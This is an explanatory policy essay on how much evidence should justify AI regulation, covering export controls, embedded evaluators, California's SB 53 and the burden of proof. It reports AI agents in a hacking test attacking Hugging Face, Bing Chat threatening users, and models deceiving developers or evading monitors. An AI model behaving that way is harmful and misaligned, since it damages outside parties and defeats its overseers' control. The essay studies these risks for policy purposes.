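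Amodei's answer is to use outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority, and the bank can't ask her to leave. Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily and controls what they may publish. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it could publish its broadest conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them.

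This is still better than a company's unsupported word, since METR saw the evidence and could have disagreed in public, but it doesn't give the public a way to check METR. A law could do more by guaranteeing access even if a company disliked the last report, and by specifying which secrets a company may keep.

A law could also over-regulate AI. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that this would do far less harm than under-regulation. If she is right, the case for acting on weak evidence is strong. If under-regulation would do k times as much harm as over-regulation, regulating is the better choice when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1 ÷ (k + 1). That threshold is about 9% if k is 10 and about 1% if k is 100.

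The hard part is estimating k. Amodei says he feels the urgency of progress because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a slowdown delayed many such cures, over-regulation would also lead to deaths. An unnecessary rule does more harm if it is hard to repeal, so Grace's asymmetry is more plausible for a speed limit that expires after a year unless legislators renew it.

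### What governments and developers had done by December

The American government's quickest and most forceful step came on 12 June, when it put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from using them. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). About two weeks later, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Anthropic restored access, according to GovConWire. Some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure had already been allowed to use Mythos 5 again.

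The government could move this fast because it already had the power to impose export controls. But these controls only determine who may use a model. They don't make it safer or slow the training of the next one, and in this case they also interrupted defenders' work. The Pentagon kept its separate ban on using Mythos and reaffirmed it the day OpenAI released Astra.

Later steps involved more cooperation. Amodei credits the White House with moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also points to the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates, but does not require, industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

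By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September.

| | Completed by early December 2026 | Announced, proposed or only begun |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Restricted access to Mythos models; METR's assessment; published loss curve and measures of pace | Embedded evaluators from several organisations; a policy on pace, due by 15 January 2027 |
| **OpenAI** | Two-week halt in reinforcement learning; largest run held until 28 August; wider monitoring; published loss trend | A revised Preparedness Framework; common limits based on loss |
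| **US government** | Export controls, imposed and then lifted | Incident hotline with China; evaluators across the industry |

Each completed action involved a single company or government. A shared limit on the pace of progress is harder to arrange, partly because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Amodei thinks only government support can solve these problems. Pachocki's proposal may avoid some of them, since each developer would adopt the limits individually, but on 4 December the two companies were still discussing what to measure.

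## How much evidence regulators should require

People who disagree about slowing AI often differ on how strong the evidence must be before a government imposes restrictions. Some researchers want solid evidence of a danger first. Others reply that companies hold much of that evidence and will not release it unless required to. AI-assisted hacking is a useful test of both views because the evidence about it grew quickly. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues could cite at least one previously unknown flaw that AI had found in real software. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws.

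### The case against waiting for proof

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Some of the state's members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Newsom wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written by seventeen researchers that year, similarly argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt rules that commit them heavily.

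Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence would lead governments to neglect some risks. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but think the available evidence on AI is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened the people using it, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and much of the research comes from companies that new rules would affect.

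A clean safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so they should have reassured engineers much less than they did.

The hacking case supports the point about disclosure. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May 2026, about six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. An official who asked in June whether AI agents might attack someone on their own would have had less evidence than OpenAI did.

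Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules they did not want. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside one from the 2024 letter to Newsom and ask readers to guess which is which.

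The companies behind those campaigns often knew that the evidence was stronger than they claimed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive explained that "doubt is our product". The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Similarly, ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

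The similar wording proves little by itself, because someone with honest doubts about a bad rule would also ask for more evidence. The tobacco and oil companies were at fault because they hid evidence they already had. AI companies have a mixed record on disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI both published alarming results about their own models' hacking ability. But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's assessment of its research. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

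### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of any model that can break into well-defended computers. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to test each model for hacking ability and report the results. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule.

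They argue that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules. Under these rules, developers would register their most capable models with the government, including those they use only internally. Developers would also assess the models' risks, have an independent party do the same, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors.

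Without a legal duty to keep records, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. Lawyers commonly advise them that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that never investigates has no such email, so the law can end up rewarding companies for not investigating. If every developer has to keep records that courts can see, poor records become a liability too.

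Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. Counting their results by goal gives the following totals out of 15.

| Jurisdiction | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

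The only goal that the United States, Britain and Canada had all met was setting up a government institute for AI safety. No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' records. These are counts of laws and institutions, so they don't measure how much useful evidence anyone obtained.

Developers might object that reporting duties will lead to tighter restrictions later. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the evidence persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A more serious limitation is that a process rule doesn't itself prevent harm. If a model's hacking ability jumps, the government may learn of it a month earlier under a reporting duty, but officials still need the power and the will to act in that time.

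### The objection from Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the best-known critics of acting on speculative AI risks. They mainly criticize estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for these estimates.

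Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids will hit from physics and the record of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on the chart. The median was 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

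Track records can't show whose forecasts of very rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Only about one forecast in 100 would differ, and then only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better.

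They also argue on moral grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts a technology owes the public a better explanation than "an expert guessed 10%."

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of estimates of extinction risk is largely convincing. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which needs evidence as much as the claims they reject. If they had to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts, yet Todd's review found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts had. The review covered AI abilities, not extinction, but it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters'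 lower figures.

The objection is much weaker for hacking, where the evidence is easy to check. For risks like this, Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about the remedy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, they favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They set a higher bar for measures that respond to harm that has not happened, restrict companies not directly responsible, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

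The history of computer security gives them some support. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than unaided people can. Attackers have used these tools, but so have defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI models to gain a few months at most, since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They would use that time to help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their security weaknesses.

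Two events since then support different conclusions. In June the executive branch of the American government put export controls on Anthropic's models without a new law, and the controls interrupted defenders' work, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would have predicted. In July, however, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was directly responsible, so one of the main arguments against restricting developers did not apply. Better defences at Hugging Face might have helped, but the most direct remedy was for OpenAI to contain its tests.

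Resilience can replace restrictions only if somebody pays for it, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in it. Building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while an executive order requires only one decision.

### Whether scientists will agree in time

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the risks are much greater than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but has some sympathy for their standard of proof. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Strict rules slow both institutions but let people with different starting beliefs agree on some facts. She expects that if governments relaxed these rules, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation.

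Cotra worries that AI may advance faster than scientists can gather evidence and agree on what it shows. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, but scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. AI can change too quickly even for a single experiment. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they did not want to risk having to work without AI.

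She still thinks scientists could agree early enough to support serious technical standards, because each new model gives them more to study. She may be right about some risks, such as hacking, where the software's maintainers can confirm a flaw within weeks of a model finding it. Scientists will probably take longer to agree on whether people could lose control of AI, because they have no settled way to measure that.

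In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence about loss of control. She considers most of the safety claims companies make too vague to verify, although many proposals call for outsiders to verify them. She thinks investigators would do better to form hypotheses and test them. For example, an investigator studying AI agents that hack might test the hypothesis that a company's monitors would catch an escape within an hour.

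She gives three reasons for publishing the results. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share safety methods in private, so they mostly learn from one another's public reports. Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from fast progress, so they might recommend different trade-offs. Publication would also let readers judge whether the investigators had done a good job. This last reason applies to METR too, whose report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

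METR's assessment of Anthropic a few weeks later showed how hard this is when a company controls what outsiders may publish. In hacking cases, a detailed account of how monitors work could also help an attacker, or a future model, avoid them. Investigators could publish how often the monitors failed and share the details only with people who run similar systems.

### What California adopted

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting report draws on both sides of the debate. One of its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, was also the first author of the 2024 call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticised.

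As sceptics often do, Bommasani and colleagues ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with a search engine or other existing tools. But they also count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, so governments need not wait until someone is harmed. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Like Casper and colleagues, they recommend rules that generate evidence.

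Bommasani and colleagues use hacking as a historical example of why early choices matter, since later ones have to work around them. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that was meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. The authorities prosecuted him, but much of the underlying design stayed in place and was very hard to change by the time the internet had become a commercial network.

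Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law turned several of the report's ideas into duties, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also includes the idea of marginal risk, since a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

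The law is weaker on independent checks. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and any catastrophic harm that has already happened. The main exception to this requirement of actual harm is when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage and apparently injured nobody, so it would probably have been reportable only under this exception. Even that is debatable, because the exception doesn't cover deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the agents were taking a hacking test at the time.

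Much of the evidence will also stay out of public view. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public will get an anonymized annual summary.

The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. An obvious subject is the law's computing threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below.

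### Google DeepMind's test for each risk

A developer with limited staff also has to decide which risks to work on before there is much evidence. For most harms, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and then fixing it. They argue that rules that come too early can do more harm than good, citing airline deregulation, which brought economic gains without making flying less safe. This approach fails for harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule it out by calculation before testing a bomb.

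For severe harms, Shah and colleagues start work on safeguards immediately if researchers can foresee how the necessary ability would arise from current methods. Otherwise, they defer the risk until more is known, because safeguards are much easier to design once it is clear how an ability works. In April 2025, they chose to work on hacking and on AI that does research the way people do, but deferred the possibility of AI directly editing its own weights.

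Deferring risks until they are foreseeable saves effort on dangers that may never take the form people imagine, but it relies on those risks becoming foreseeable early enough. If safeguards take two years to develop and a dangerous ability becomes foreseeable only one year ahead, the developer will be a year late even though it applied the test correctly. The test would be safer if it included an estimate of how long the safeguards would take, and if someone were responsible for reviewing the deferred risks.

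AI hacking passed the test a year before Mythos Preview, but society was still not ready when the model arrived. Defenders could not check and patch flaws as fast as it found them. A developer can work on its own safeguards, but it has little influence over how quickly other organizations, such as hospitals, install updates.

### Measures that make mistakes less costly

Governments and companies can take several steps that are worthwhile under a wide range of views about the danger. For hacking, these steps compare as follows.

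| Measure | What happens | Burden if the danger proves small |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Developers publish what their models can break into | Staff time and some commercial secrets |
| Incident reporting | Developers report escapes and break-ins | Small |
| Staged release | Defenders get a model before the public | Other customers wait for a useful product |
| Rules that expire | A limit on access ends after a year unless legislators renew it | Up to a year of needless restriction |
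| Preparation without activation | Engineers build monitors but switch them on only if a trigger occurs | Money spent on unused tools |
| General resilience | Organisations patch software and keep backups | Little, because ordinary hackers exist anyway |

Disclosure requirements give outsiders evidence before anyone suffers harm, but a company can comply with a vague document, and a precise one may help attackers. Companies should probably publish what a model can do, such as break through a hardened browser, and send the technical details only to the people who can fix the flaws it exploited.

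Incident reporting is most useful for rare events, because it pools the experience of many companies, though developers can report only what they notice. If five developers each had one escape a year, each would see a single puzzling event, while an agency that received all the reports would see one about every ten weeks and could look for a common cause.

The value of a staged release depends on how much defenders can do in the time it gives them. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. If they could repair 1,000 a month, a five-month lead over other developers would let them fix about half. A clean record during a staged release is also weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the model, because vetted defenders are the people least likely to misuse it.

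An expiry date keeps a mistaken rule from becoming entrenched, so less evidence is needed to justify adopting it. But the expiry date helps only if legislators know more when they vote again. A one-year limit on access to hacking models should therefore come with a duty to collect data on attacks during that year. The rule may lapse because legislators are busy or divided, even though the evidence supports it. Companies may also do little to comply with a rule they expect to outlast.

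Preparing a safeguard without using it can be much cheaper than using it from the start. Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million to build and $8 million to run, and there is a 10% chance of needing it. Building it and running it only if needed costs $2.8 million on average, compared with $10 million for running it immediately. The saving disappears if nobody switches the system on in time. OpenAI made this mistake in July, when it had monitors that would probably have caught the agents but didn't switch them on in time. Prepared safeguards also go out of date, so developers have to keep testing them on new models.

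Measures that build general resilience need the least evidence about AI to justify them, because good backups help a hospital recover from an attack whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. It also treats reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy, a position close to that of Casper and colleagues. But resilience depends on thousands of organisations acting separately, and those with the least money for security often have the oldest systems. It also works better against a steady stream of attacks than against a single attack that hits the same software everywhere on the same day.

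### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is unclear for 40 models, 2 of which are dangerous. If developers have to prove safety, all 40 are held back, including 38 safe ones. If regulators have to prove danger, all 40 are released, including the 2 dangerous ones. Putting the burden on developers is better only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

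There are good arguments for making developers prove that their models are safe. The developer knows the most about the model, can test it most cheaply and profits from selling it. Requiring this proof will also lead companies to pay for better tests, leaving fewer cases unclear. A company that may sell its model unless somebody proves it dangerous gains nothing from a test that might show a problem.

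A strict requirement to prove safety could amount to a ban on general-purpose models, because nobody can prove that such a model is safe in every use. It could also favor large companies, which can afford much more testing than small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, who should also have to show that their risk estimates are not inflated. This argument is strongest when a government wants to ban something that many people use and the evidence of danger is one group's intuition.

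The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. A developer can reasonably be required to test its model for hacking ability and hand over the results, even if the regulator then has to make the case for restricting it. Casper and colleagues propose something close to this, which addresses the problem of secrecy without requiring anyone to prove that a model is harmless.

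The burden of proof could then depend on how easily the decision can be reversed. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it later, so the regulator might have to show that the model is dangerous. Publishing the weights of a model that can break into hardened systems is permanent, so it makes more sense for the developer to show that the release is safe. A halt in training falls in between, because developers can resume, but a long halt is expensive and might let a less careful rival take the lead.

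### Questions that evidence may not answer in time

All of this assumes that better evidence will eventually arrive. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that on some questions it will arrive too late to change course. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is now chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation he helped to found. He puts the chance that AI smarter than people will kill everyone at about 50%, and wants to pause AI development now. He uses the figure to convey that several basic disagreements remain unresolved, and does not claim that it is precise.

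Irving expects no answer because of the step from human-level to superhuman AI. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he accepts that companies' plans for keeping AI under control might work. But in Reed's summary, all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20.

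A developer can find out how well a model hacks before releasing it by testing it on copies of real software, though the July break-in showed that such tests carry risks of their own. But nobody can test whether a method controls superhuman AI without having superhuman AI, and if the method fails, the test itself could be disastrous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to Irving's 50%, since unresolved questions do not by themselves imply even odds. Suppose three independent questions are each equally likely to have a good or a bad answer. The risk of extinction is 87.5% if one bad answer is enough to cause it, but 12.5% if it takes three. Weaker models should also provide some evidence about stronger ones, especially if progress is as gradual as Shah and colleagues assume.

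Irving's argument about timing doesn't depend on the 50%, however. A regulator could ask developers which experiment would settle a disputed question, and whether they could run it before building the system. If they could, waiting for the result may be sensible. If no such experiment exists, the regulator can't learn the answer by waiting and has to decide on the evidence already available. A pause could still reduce the danger by giving researchers time to develop better methods of control, but they might not find out whether those methods were good enough until someone used them.
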